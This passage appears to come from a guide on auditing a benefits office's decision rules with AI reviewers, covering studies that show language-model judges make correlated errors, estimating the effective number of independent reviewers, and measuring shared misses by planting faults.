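Similar reviewers agree more often, which can make the audit look more thorough than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. An auditor could estimate the total number of faults in the same way, by multiplying the numbers two reviewers found and dividing by the number both found. Suppose there are 100 faults and each reviewer finds 80. If the reviewers are independent and 64 of the faults they find are the same, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 64, or 100. If they are similar and 72 are the same, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89. The similar reviewers have found 88 faults between them, so the auditor would expect one more when there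 are actually 12.

The 60% figure is realistic for some of the best recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 questions. The models were wrong about 8% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that error rate, when one model is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is

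0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

instead of 0.08 for independent models. Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three models, the result is 1.4. In their tests, frontier models from different companies had errors about as strongly correlated as those of three models from Google.

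Earlier research found the same problem in many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

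*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. All nine judge models it tested gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Using a different model from the one that wrote the rules therefore doesn't ensure an independent audit.

Adding more AI reviewers helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two.

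A majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. An office checking whether code follows benefits law should therefore investigate a lone objection instead of letting the other reviewers outvote it.

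In most of these tests, models answered questions or judged text, so the results may not predict how often models miss the same fault in a decision rule. Song's experiment is closer to an audit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. In the main comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54.

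Using a different reviewer still helped. One review by each model found 85 errors in total, while two reviews by the original model found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer, not just a different one. The counts are approximate because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

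The reviewers caught omissions much less often than wrong facts. When GPT-5.4 also had the original request, it found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. This suggests that an audit could easily miss faults such as a missing instruction for blank fields, which can matter as much as a wrong limit.

People also tend to miss the same things. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. In 429 of a million test cases, at least two of the 48 AI-written programs failed, compared with about 115 cases expected by chance. Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

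When Ron and colleagues combined three programs by majority vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. A second AI reviewer can also be worth having even if it makes some of the same errors as the first, as long as the office doesn't treat it as fully independent.

A reviewer with different information may add more than another model with the same prompt. One reviewer could compare the benefits program with the law, another could run it on real applications, and a caseworker could look for situations that neither the law nor the data describes well. People may also make more varied mistakes than models. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites research in which model-written tests tended to target errors typical of models and miss the more varied errors human programmers make.

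The office can measure how often both reviewers miss the same fault by planting faults in copies of its rules and giving both reviewers the copies. If the first reviewer misses 10 of 50 faults and the second misses 6 of those 10, the pair misses 12%. The planted faults should include omissions, such as a rule that doesn't specify what to do when the address date is blank. A person who knows the office's work should write the faults, since a model might plant only the kinds that other models already check for.
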